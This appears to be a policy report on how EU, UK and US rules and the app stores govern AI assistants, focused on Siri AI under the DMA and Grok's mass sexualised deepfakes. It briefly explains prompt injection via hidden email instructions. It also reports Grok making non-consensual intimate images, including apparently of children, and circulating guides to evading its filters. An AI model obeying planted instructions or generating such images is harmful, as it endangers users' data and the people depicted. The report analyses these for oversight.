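Based on current evidence, SB 53 probably does not cover Apple, but the public cannot verify this. Publishing the amount of compute used to train Cloud Pro could confirm it, if the figure is below 10^26 operations.

### Why Siri AI is missing from European iPhones

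The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission has designated Apple's iOS and iPadOS under the Act, so Article 6(7) requires Apple to give other companies free access to the operating-system features that its own services use. If Siri AI can read a message and act on it inside another app, Apple must let rival assistants do the same with the user's consent.

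When Apple introduced Siri AI, it announced the same day that it would not release the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple Watch owners there won't get it either, because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI, and developers in the EU can't test its features in their iPhone apps. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed an "extreme interpretation" of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It argued that it would have to let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases, open files and operate other apps without the user's continuing control.

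An assistant that reads email can encounter a message with hidden instructions to forward the user's passwords, and it may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. BNN Bloomberg reported that experts agree that giving outside services access to phone operating systems could endanger security and privacy, though some doubted that privacy was Google's main reason for resisting similar demands.

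Apple's proposed solution was the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary between rival assistants and the phone. Apple has described it only in outline. If a user asked a rival assistant to send a photo, the assistant would presumably pass the request to Apple's software, which would check it and carry it out. The plan would have limited the data assistants could access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026). Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU while it phased in the intermediary over 18 months.

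The Commission described the same plan as a request for an exemption. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only". He argued that no other AI agent would have an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during those 18 months. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law, and that a delay might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market.

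The Commission's objection to the timetable in Apple's plan is persuasive, because people form habits with an assistant and rivals could find it hard to overcome a lead of a year and a half. The plan's security design is much harder to judge. Apple promised rivals safe access to the same features and capabilities as Siri AI, but did not explain how the intermediary would make that access safe.

Apple's security argument also applies to Siri AI, which reads the same messages and operates the same apps, so hidden instructions could hijack it too. Apple may have defended Siri AI better than an unknown start-up would defend its own assistant, but it has published no figures on how often such attacks succeed. Those figures would be the most direct evidence for Apple's claim that access is safe for its own assistant but dangerous for others.

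Apple did not withhold Siri AI from Macs in the EU. The legal reason is that the Commission has not designated the Mac's operating system, so Apple doesn't have to give rival assistants equal access there. This suggests that the obligation to rivals, more than the technology, determined where Europeans could use Siri AI. It doesn't show that opening the iPhone to rivals would be safe, because phones hold more intimate data and people carry them everywhere.

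The law leaves Apple some room for caution. A gatekeeper may take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the integrity of its system, if it can justify them. For instance, Apple might require every assistant, including Siri, to ask the user before making a payment. It could also release Siri AI's features one at a time, as it became ready to open each one to rivals.

In February 2024 Apple announced that it would remove web apps from the iPhone's home screen in the EU, again citing security and the Digital Markets Act. It reversed the decision within weeks, after talks with the Commission. Web apps pose a much smaller risk than agents that can spend money, so the episode is only weak evidence that Apple will change its mind about Siri AI.

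### The parallel demand on Android

The Commission made a similar demand of Google. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google should let rival assistants use the Android features available to Gemini. In April it proposed measures that would let a rival assistant send an email through the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo. It issued its final decision in July, and Google has until July 2027 to comply.

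Google won an important concession between the draft and the decision. Twelve of the thirteen features in the draft stayed in the decision, but rivals will need certification from Google to use five of them, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026). The Commission has thus accepted that some kinds of access are sensitive enough to justify screening. The drawback is that Google will screen its own competitors. It could reject a dangerous assistant, but it could also be slow to approve a good one. Published criteria and a right of appeal to someone outside Google would reduce that problem.

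Google has a year to open Android while Gemini stays on sale, but the Commission refused Apple 18 months for Siri AI. Apple could reasonably ask why. The reason is partly procedural, because a decision of this kind sets out what a gatekeeper must do and does not determine whether it has complied so far, so Google has not received an exemption. Gemini will still keep its advantage for much of that year. Certification might also be a compromise for the iPhone, since it would give Apple some of the control it wanted from the Trusted System Agent.

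The maximum fine under the Digital Markets Act is 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements, compared with 3% under the AI Act's rules on models. A company in Apple's position therefore risks a larger fine for launching an assistant that shuts out rivals than for failing to test the model behind it properly.

Relations between Apple and the EU have improved a little since June. Apple's Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). On 13 October, Apple added a sentence to its European marketing saying that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). The same day, Apple left the EU out of the launch of HomeView, a home tablet with a speaker.

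There appears to have been no agreement on Siri AI by early December. The Commission could open proceedings like those on Android to specify what access Apple must give, and it would then have six months to decide.

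## Grok on X

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, and the social network X lets its users call on Grok in their posts. SpaceX owns both companies, so there is little of the doubt about who built what that surrounds Siri AI. From late December 2025, X users had Grok turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images, which Grok then posted publicly. The European Commission and two British regulators opened investigations within weeks, but none of them appears to have reached a decision by early December 2026. The EU has meanwhile banned AI systems that can produce such images and lack adequate safeguards.

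### The images and X's response

On 29 December 2025 X released a feature that let users edit photographs with Grok without the consent or knowledge of the people in them. SpaceDaily reported that an instruction as short as "put her in a bikini" was enough to produce an edit.

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online harm. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok posted on X over 11 days, and sorted them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH's table, which appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, classes 12,995 of the 20,000 as sexualised. Scaled up, that gives

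(12,995 ÷ 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million images.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at about 190 images a minute. CCDH estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to depict children.

Sampling error in the larger figure is small, with a 95% margin of only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on roughly 100 images in the random sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,500 to 27,500. Classification errors could matter as much. If the software misclassified one sexualised adult in a thousand as a child, it would add about 3,000 images to the estimate for children, and it could also have missed real cases.

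A more conservative count by The New York Times (2026) found that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. Neither figure measures how many images were illegal, since a sexualised image can be lawful or show nobody real. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is stronger wording than CCDH's. According to The New York Times, Grok's output over a few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites.

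According to The Independent, X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on edits that undress people on 14 January. The first step was a weak remedy because paying users could still make these edits. By then, several countries had banned Grok or opened inquiries, and some critics wanted Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores.

The second step left gaps. Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app still undressed people in photographs. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) said Reuters had found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users told it that the person had not consented. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels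 non consentis* (2026) reported that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly.

xAI had few people working on such problems. Vergnolle cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Its Seoul promises and safety framework deal mainly with catastrophic risks.

### X's duties under the Digital Services Act

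As a very large online platform, X must assess the systemic risks of its service and related systems, including illegal content and gender-based violence, at least once a year. It must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. At least once a year, X must pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met these duties. If the auditor recommends changes, X has a month to explain how it will make them or why it will not.

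The Act also requires platforms to assess their risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, because an annual assessment can miss a feature launched a week later. X would have had to consider before 29 December what people might do with a tool that edits strangers' photographs. Testers could probably have found the problem in minutes by typing the instructions that users typed later. X could then have added filters, restricted the tool to pictures of consenting people, or delayed its launch.

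An audit offers much less protection against a sudden harm. The flood of images that CCDH measured lasted 11 days, and an auditor might not examine it until months later. The auditor can still check whether X did a proper assessment before the launch, and a platform that expects this check has a reason to do the assessment.

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report on Grok's features before launching them. The same day, the Commission extended an earlier investigation into the software that chooses which posts X's users see.

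Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", although it acknowledged that people work hard to evade its controls. The reports' discussion of protecting minors was mostly about checking users' ages and limiting their access to the platform, which would do little for a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

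X could argue that its reports don't need to cover Grok because Grok is another company's product. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. This conclusion is persuasive for the version of Grok that posts on X, where its images reach the same audience as any other post. It is harder to apply to Grok's separate website, where people can make images without using X.

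The annual reports are weaker evidence about the editing feature, because a report written before the feature existed could hardly describe it. Whether X prepared a report before launch is a more direct question. If it did not, the Commission would only have to show that the feature was likely to have a critical impact, and the events of the 11 days after launch make that easy to believe.

The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle's article appeared. The Commission does not appear to have issued preliminary findings, in which it tells a company how it thinks the company broke the law. It has issued them to TikTok, over a feed that leads users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The maximum fine for breaking the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

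Vergnolle regards the case as a test of the whole Act, because few kinds of content are as clearly illegal as child sexual abuse material. She argues that if the Commission cannot act here, it will struggle to act on disinformation or addictive design. However, the Commission has to prove that X's precautions were inadequate, which takes longer than proving that the images existed. X's duty is to assess and reduce risks, and a platform can do both properly and still fail to stop every illegal image.

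### Designation of ChatGPT and other assistants

The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026, which brought OpenAI under the same duties, and the company has until the end of December to comply. The Commission designated no other chatbot in that round. Grok on X and Meta AI on Instagram do not need their own designations because they are part of platforms that are already designated.

Grok's separate app and website are probably too small to qualify. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok in the last quarter of 2025. The Act's threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, so Grok would reach it only if more than half of its users were there.

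ChatGPT raises a question similar to the one about X's reports, because the Commission classed it as a search engine and editing a photograph is not search. OpenAI might argue that its risk assessments need not cover its image tools, and the Commission could answer that the tools are a related system. A decision in the Grok case on what counts as "related" would help settle this.

### Ofcom and the limits of the Online Safety Act

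Britain's Online Safety Act applies mainly to services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites. Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists X's duties to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once X knows about it. The most serious kinds include intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

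Ofcom called X's restrictions of 14 January a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it was not also investigating xAI. The Act does not cover a chatbot that only lets users interact with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot makes. In February, the law treated an intimate deepfake differently depending on where Grok produced it.

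| Where Grok makes the image | Position under the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|
| In a public post on X | X has to prevent and remove illegal images |
| In the separate app, where other users can see it | The duties on illegal content can apply to the app |
| In a private chat, without a web search | The duties on illegal content do not apply; if the image is pornographic, the provider has to check users' ages |

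The last row means that if Grok made a pornographic image of a real woman in a private chat, the Act would require xAI to check that the user was an adult. That protects children from seeing the image but does not protect the woman in it. Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks, and the government had said it would look at how to regulate chatbots.

Ofcom then ran a behavioural audit of X and Grok in February and March, using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed the fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. On 14 October Ofcom dropped the children's duties from the investigation for the time being, without making a finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content.

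The investigation was still open in early December, almost 11 months after it began. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and consider X's response before making a final decision.

Ofcom has asked for powers to act faster. It can ask a court for an interim order, such as one that cuts a service off from advertisers or blocks access to it. But Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, told a House of Lords committee in October that this requires nearly as much evidence as a full order. He suggested that reasonable suspicion should be enough in urgent cases, and that Parliament might let Ofcom itself order a company to take temporary measures. With such a power, Ofcom might have made X switch off the editing feature in the first week of January. Griffiths accepts that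 the power would need limits, because a regulator acting on suspicion will sometimes be wrong.

### Changes in British law

Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already a crime in Britain when the editing feature appeared, whether or not AI had made the image. Creating or requesting such an image became a crime only on 6 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026). The new offence applies to the person who types the instruction, including in a private chat. It partly fills the gap in the Online Safety Act. However, the police would have to find each user separately, while a filter in Grok could stop thousands at once.

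Platforms also face stricter rules on removal. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), reports that new rules in Britain and the United States require platforms to remove such deepfakes within 48 hours. The EU has no fixed deadline. A deadline limits how long an image stays up, but at the rate CCDH estimated, Grok could have posted more than half a million sexualised images within 48 hours.

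### The privacy investigation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. Data protection law applies to companies that decide how and why to use personal data, which includes photographs of identifiable people. The law applies whether or not the user shares what Grok produces. The ICO is therefore examining both Grok's development and its use on X, including whether the companies had a legal basis for using people's data and built in suitable safeguards (ICO, 2026).

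This lets the ICO investigate the part of the case that Ofcom could not. But if Grok generates a person who does not exist, there may be no one whose data has been misused, so the ICO may be unable to act. The ICO can impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It appears to have announced no outcome so far.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, added the ban. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

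According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's amendment, a provider can break the ban in two ways. The simpler way is to put a system on the market for the purpose of making such material. An example is an app that advertises undressing women from photographs.

The other way matters more for general chatbots. It has two conditions, and the ban applies only if the system meets both:

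1. Such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome of the system. A single freak result would not count, but an instruction that regularly produces them would.
2. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

Suitable safeguards include removing harmful images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and generated images, and detecting repeated abuse. A provider's measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so it does not have to block every attempt. The preamble gives no percentage, so neither providers nor supervisors can cite a numerical threshold.

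The provider must also account for foreseeable tricks that do not require significant technical changes to the system. This requirement would count against Grok if the public guides that Clubic described still worked. Rewording an instruction is not a technical change, and a provider can find a published guide as easily as its users can. Retraining an open-weight model to produce nude images is more likely to be a significant change. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to cover the misuse of open-weight models too.

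The ban does not apply to the images of January 2026, because Grok made them 11 months before the ban's start date. After those events, xAI could hardly claim that such images were unforeseeable. A case about Grok today would depend on whether the instructions still work reliably and whether xAI's safeguards are as good as the best available.

Many of the images that caused the outcry might still fall outside the ban on non-consensual intimate material, which covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity but not realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show neither. The prompt "put her in a bikini" would therefore usually produce an image the ban does not cover, while "remove her clothes" would often produce one it does. CCDH's published categories do not separate swimwear from nudity, so it is unclear how many of its 3 million sexualised images would break the ban.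 Someone whose picture falls outside the ban may still have a claim under national laws on privacy or the right to one's own image. The separate ban on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent.

Enforcement has begun slowly. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU just after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)). The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

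The missing national frameworks matter little for Grok, which the AI Office supervises, but a great deal for small websites that run on someone else's model, because national authorities are mostly responsible for those. These sites are also too small for the heaviest duties of the Digital Services Act. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 of these and similar sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them on the sites. Only eight had a manipulated image still online. For another 22, a page with their name and biography or portrait linked directly to tools for making such an image.

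### The model's maker, the platform and SpaceX

The rules divide responsibility between xAI and X in different ways.

| Rule | xAI, which makes Grok | X, which runs the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | No duties unless the Commission designates a service of its own | Assess Grok's risks before launch, reduce them, and submit to an audit |
| Online Safety Act | Duties only for parts of the separate Grok service, such as age checks for pornography | Assess the risk of illegal images, prevent them and remove them |
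| UK data protection law | Use personal data lawfully and build in safeguards | The same, for its own use of the data |
| EU nudification ban | Keep Grok off the market unless its safeguards are adequate | Not use Grok for the purpose of making such images |

As the last row shows, the nudification ban requires little of a platform that merely uses another company's system. Under the AI Act, a deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making prohibited images. X presumably offered Grok to attract and keep users, so it could argue that its users were responsible for the images. A person who makes such an image for private reasons is not a deployer, so only other laws, such as criminal law, apply to them.

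A platform cannot avoid its obligations by licensing a model and selling the result as its own. If X had bought an image model from an outside laboratory and launched it as "X Photo Editor", X would be the system's provider, like the phone maker in the earlier example. The ban applies to finished systems, so on the most natural reading, the duty to have adequate safeguards would fall on X more than on the laboratory.

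SpaceX's ownership of both X and xAI changes little in this table. X has to assess Grok's risks whether Grok comes from a sister company or an unrelated one. Ofcom could not extend its case to images made privately in xAI's separate app just because X and xAI share an owner. The AI Office would supervise Grok on X even if the two companies were unrelated, because X is a very large platform.

Common ownership leaves X with fewer excuses. A platform that licenses a model may be unable to retrain it or inspect its training data, but X and xAI can coordinate changes to the model, the filters and the social network, and SpaceX can order them to do so. Even a platform with an outside supplier could switch a feature off or restrict it to paying users, as X did on 9 January. The case also suggests that common ownership does not make a product safe, since the Grok feature launched without adequate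 safeguards even though nobody had to negotiate them with a supplier.

Ownership could also affect the size of a fine, because the caps depend on turnover or revenue, and a regulator might try to include the whole group's. SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market listing documents, according to Clubic.

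## App stores as a checkpoint for AI apps

Apple and Google can keep an AI app off most phones. Apple reviews every app before listing it, and both companies can remove an app later. Most of their requirements for AI apps come from their own rules. Some US states have recently passed laws for app stores and operating systems, but those laws concern users' ages and are not specific to AI apps.

### What the stores require

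Apple's *App Review Guidelines* ban "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and hold developers responsible for everything in their apps, including a chatbot that runs on a remote server. Apps that offer such chatbots must filter objectionable material and let users report it. Since June 2026, Apple has also told developers that if it finds banned content, it will ask them for an improvement plan and may remove the app until they show progress, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026).

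Google's policy on AI-generated content covers apps in which a chatbot is a central feature and apps that generate images or video. Users must be able to report offensive content to the app's developer without leaving the app, and Google holds developers responsible for what their apps generate. Unlike Chinese regulators, neither store sets a pass mark for AI apps, such as the share of dangerous requests an app has to refuse.

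Both stores base age ratings on developers' answers to a questionnaire. Apple revised its questions and warned developers that they could not update their apps after 31 January 2026 without answering them, according to a notice quoted in *Apple’s age rating deadline*. From November, developers must also declare whether an app has a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Apple rates such apps 18+. Brazilian law requires an adult rating for these apps, but in most other countries the rating is Apple's own choice.

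Apple has a separate rule for apps that send personal data to another company's model. The rule has mentioned "third-party AI" by name since November 2025. According to a rejection notice that a developer posted in *My App Review Rejection*, the app must explain what data it sends, identify who receives it, and ask the user's permission first. Users therefore learn something about the app's supply chain, but not how safe the supplier's model is.

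| Subject | Stores' own rules | Related law |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Both stores ban sexual content and apps that undress people | In the EU, Apple and Google must assess and reduce their stores' systemic risks |
| Reporting tools | Both stores require them in many AI apps | EU law requires platforms to let people report illegal content |
| Age ratings | Both stores require them | Brazil, South Korea and Vietnam have their own requirements |
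| Data sent to another firm's AI | Apple requires disclosure and permission | Data protection laws also restrict sharing |
| Labels on AI content | No general rule | China requires stores to check developers' materials |
| Age checks and parental consent | Optional parental controls | Texas requires both |

The EU duty in the first row applies because the European Commission designated the App Store and Google Play as very large online platforms in 2023.

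### The request to remove X and Grok

On 9 January 2026, during the outcry over Grok's sexualised images, Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X had dealt with its policy violations (Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026)). Apple has long defended its control of the App Store by claiming that its reviews keep users safer. The senators argued that tolerating Grok would undermine this defence with the public and in court, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026).

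Neither company removed either app. Apple privately pressured the developers, but the public learned of this only in April, when NBC News obtained Apple's reply to the senators. Apple wrote that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not, according to passages quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Apple rejected an update to Grok and warned that it could remove the app, then approved a later version. As of April, Google had not published a reply, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*.

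Rejecting an update is a weak way to stop a chatbot from making harmful images. Grok generates images on xAI's servers, so the version that stayed in the store could still produce them. The rejection mattered mainly as a threat to remove the app. Removal would have stopped new downloads, but existing users could normally have kept using the app, and Grok's website would have stayed open.

Grok's apps did improve. When the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a non-profit research group, tested them on iPhones and Android phones for an April report, they refused to remove women's clothes in uploaded photographs. Regulators in several countries were pressing xAI at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much Apple contributed. Apple's secrecy also meant that other developers couldn't learn from the case what standard their own apps had to meet.

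### The search for nudification apps

In January, the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) had looked for other apps that could do what Grok had done. For TTP's *Broken Promises*, researchers searched both app stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with dozens of apps from a list supplied by CNBC. Using AI-generated photographs of fictional women, they asked image and video generators to undress a clothed woman and tried to get face-swap apps to put her face on a nude body. They used only free features, and where an app had none, they looked at the templates it advertised.

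They found 47 such apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. Since 38 were in both, the total was

47 + 55 − 38 = 64 different apps.

The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that these apps had more than 705 million downloads worldwide and $117 million in revenue. Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so together they could have received up to $35 million. However, many of the apps are general photo or video editors, and the figures cover all their uses. The download count therefore does not show how many people used them to undress someone.

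After the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) and CNBC contacted Apple and Google, Apple told CNBC it had removed 28 of the apps, though TTP counted 27. Google removed 31. TTP's *Dangerous by Design* describes a second test in April, in which researchers used new accounts to search for seven terms and tested the first ten apps for each.

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Apps found in January | 47 | 55 |
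| Removed after the January study | 27 or 28 | 31 |
| Different apps in the April search results | 46 | 49 |
| Of these, able to undress women | 18 (39%) | 20 (41%) |
| Removed after the April study | 15 | 7 |

TTP chose search terms likely to turn up such apps, so the 40% rate does not describe the stores as a whole. A working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown is more informative about face-swap apps, a common category. The researchers tested 155 of them by hand, and 109 could make non-consensual nude images, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*.

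TTP's counts also depend on its decision to include apps that put women in bikinis, which some developers dispute. The maker of Kindroid, a companion app, told TTP that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition". Reface, a face-swap app, said Google had investigated it after the January report and found that it complied with every policy. But many of the apps TTP tested produced full or partial nudity, which both stores clearly prohibit.

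The April study found that the stores were also promoting some of these apps. In three of the seven Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for an app that could undress women, and Apple sells and places those advertisements itself. TTP also found 31 apps rated suitable for minors. Google replied that the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings in its store. That answers only part of the criticism, because Google decides whether to list an app.

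Apple and Google could have run the same searches themselves, so most of these failures look like poor enforcement of existing rules. Outside pressure did change some apps. By April, two that had produced nudity in January produced nothing more revealing than a bikini.

### Apps that change after review

Some developers hide what their apps do. A Wired investigation quoted in Tsai's *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026) found a network of more than 400 linked domains and apps, many of them disguised as language tutors, workout coaches or other everyday services. When someone downloaded one of the apps, it sent details such as the person's location and language to a server, which determined whether the app showed a harmless version or one that made explicit images from uploaded photographs. Arriving through an ad on one of Meta's platforms seems to have been one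 trigger for the explicit version.

An Apple reviewer who opened such an app in the ordinary way would probably have seen a workout coach. The network advertised on Meta's platforms and accepted payment through Apple and Google, so all three companies had a chance to notice it.

Apple tightened its App Store rules on 16 October, according to *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026). Developers must now proactively prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. A separate rule covers apps that misrepresent themselves during review and change afterwards. Apple said that in the previous year it had kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse.

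Tsai, a software developer, objects that Apple's rules already banned these apps and that its review process cannot defend against this kind of deception. Tsai is largely right about review before listing, but Apple could still catch more of these apps by testing them again after approval, from ordinary accounts in different countries and through the ads that bring in customers.

Honest developers can also cause this problem, in a milder form. A chatbot's supplier can replace the model on its server overnight without changing the app on the phone. Apple may have approved an app that refused a dangerous request in March, but that approval is little evidence of how the app will respond in June.

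### Laws on users' ages

Texas, Utah and California have each passed a law that uses the store or the operating system to establish how old a user is.

| Law | Main duty | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, SB 2420 | Stores verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent for minors' downloads and purchases | In force since a court order in May 2026, during an appeal |
| Utah, SB 142 | Similar to Texas | Passed in 2025; not yet in effect in July 2026 |
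| California, AB 1043 | Operating systems ask for the user's age and pass an age bracket to apps | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Texas law was due to take effect in January 2026, but federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025 because it likely violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He compared it to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before letting a child in. In late May the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Texas enforce the law during the state's appeal, which it said would probably succeed (Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*).

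On 6 July the Supreme Court let Texas's app age verification law stay in effect, without giving reasons (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). The Fifth Circuit planned an expedited hearing for early August, but no final ruling appears to have followed by early December.

Under the Texas law, developers must say which of four age groups their app suits: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adults. Apple has applied the law to new accounts in Texas since 4 June, so a teenager with an older account may not have gone through the checks. Parents can withdraw their consent, and they must consent again if an app changes significantly. Adding a chatbot to a homework app could well count as a significant change, but Apple leaves that decision to the developer.

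California's law, as signed in October 2025, is less demanding. When an adult sets up a device for a child, the operating system asks for the child's age or date of birth but does not require identification. Apps then request a signal that gives only the child's age bracket. The law treats a developer who receives the signal as knowing that bracket, so a chatbot company could not easily claim that it mistook a 12-year-old for an adult. No court appears to have blocked the law.

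Texas argues that its law lets parents review the commercial transactions that stores and developers propose to their children (MediaPost's *Texas Urges Court To Uphold Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026)). This argument fits subscriptions better than free apps, although a child may also have to accept a contract to use a free app. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the law a "full-scale, first-of-its-kind assault on the First Amendment" in papers quoted in MediaPost's *Tech Group* (2026). The group's strongest practical point is that adults have to give up personal data to download even harmless apps. California's approach largely avoids this problem, but a child who sets up a device alone can lie about their age.

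### Store, app or model

The main argument for placing duties on app stores is efficiency. Apple and Google already hold users' accounts, so one age check can serve thousands of apps, including those from developers too small to build their own. A store can also remove a developer who ignores complaints. Several messages that TTP sent to app makers bounced, and a regulator might also have trouble reaching them.

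An app store's operator does not see what happens inside an app, and a parent who approves a chatbot cannot predict what it will later say. The app's developer can adjust answers to the user's age, read reports of abuse and suspend accounts, which is why both stores make developers responsible for content. Some developers, however, know very little about the third-party model their app uses, which weakens this arrangement.

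In April TTP tested the app Uncensored AI, which displayed a warning that xAI might process users' images and then produced a topless picture on request. Its developer said he "had no idea" that Grok could make such extreme content. He tightened the app's moderation settings and kept using Grok. The app had apparently followed Apple's disclosure rule but broken its nudity rule. Grok's own apps were blocking such requests at the time.

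This is good evidence for giving the model's maker a share of the duty. If xAI had applied the same refusals by default to outside developers, it could have protected people from every app built on Grok, including apps no store had found. A model's maker is less able to check users' ages, since it often has no direct contact with them. It also cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that others have already made.

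The most sensible way to divide these duties is by what each company can control. The model's maker can by default block requests to undress real people, the developer can test the finished app and adapt it to the user's age, and the app store can give the developer that age and remove apps whose safeguards fail. If duties overlap, each company may rely on the others, so a law would need to specify what each must do.

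### Ways around the store

An AI service can reach users through a browser without an app store's approval. Apple recommends the open internet to developers who dislike its rules. A nudification company whose app is removed from both stores can send customers to a website, as many already do. A chatbot's website also may not receive the age signals that its app receives.

People can also install apps from outside the official stores (sideloading). Android has long allowed this. On iPhones, Apple permits other app marketplaces in the EU and Japan, where it still checks apps against a shorter list of rules. The spring 2026 list included the rules on hidden features, honest age ratings and third-party AI, but not the bans on pornography. In October, Apple added that it would block apps that facilitate child exploitation from these marketplaces too. An openly advertised nudification app could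 therefore pass Apple's checks for another marketplace and still break the EU's ban on such systems.

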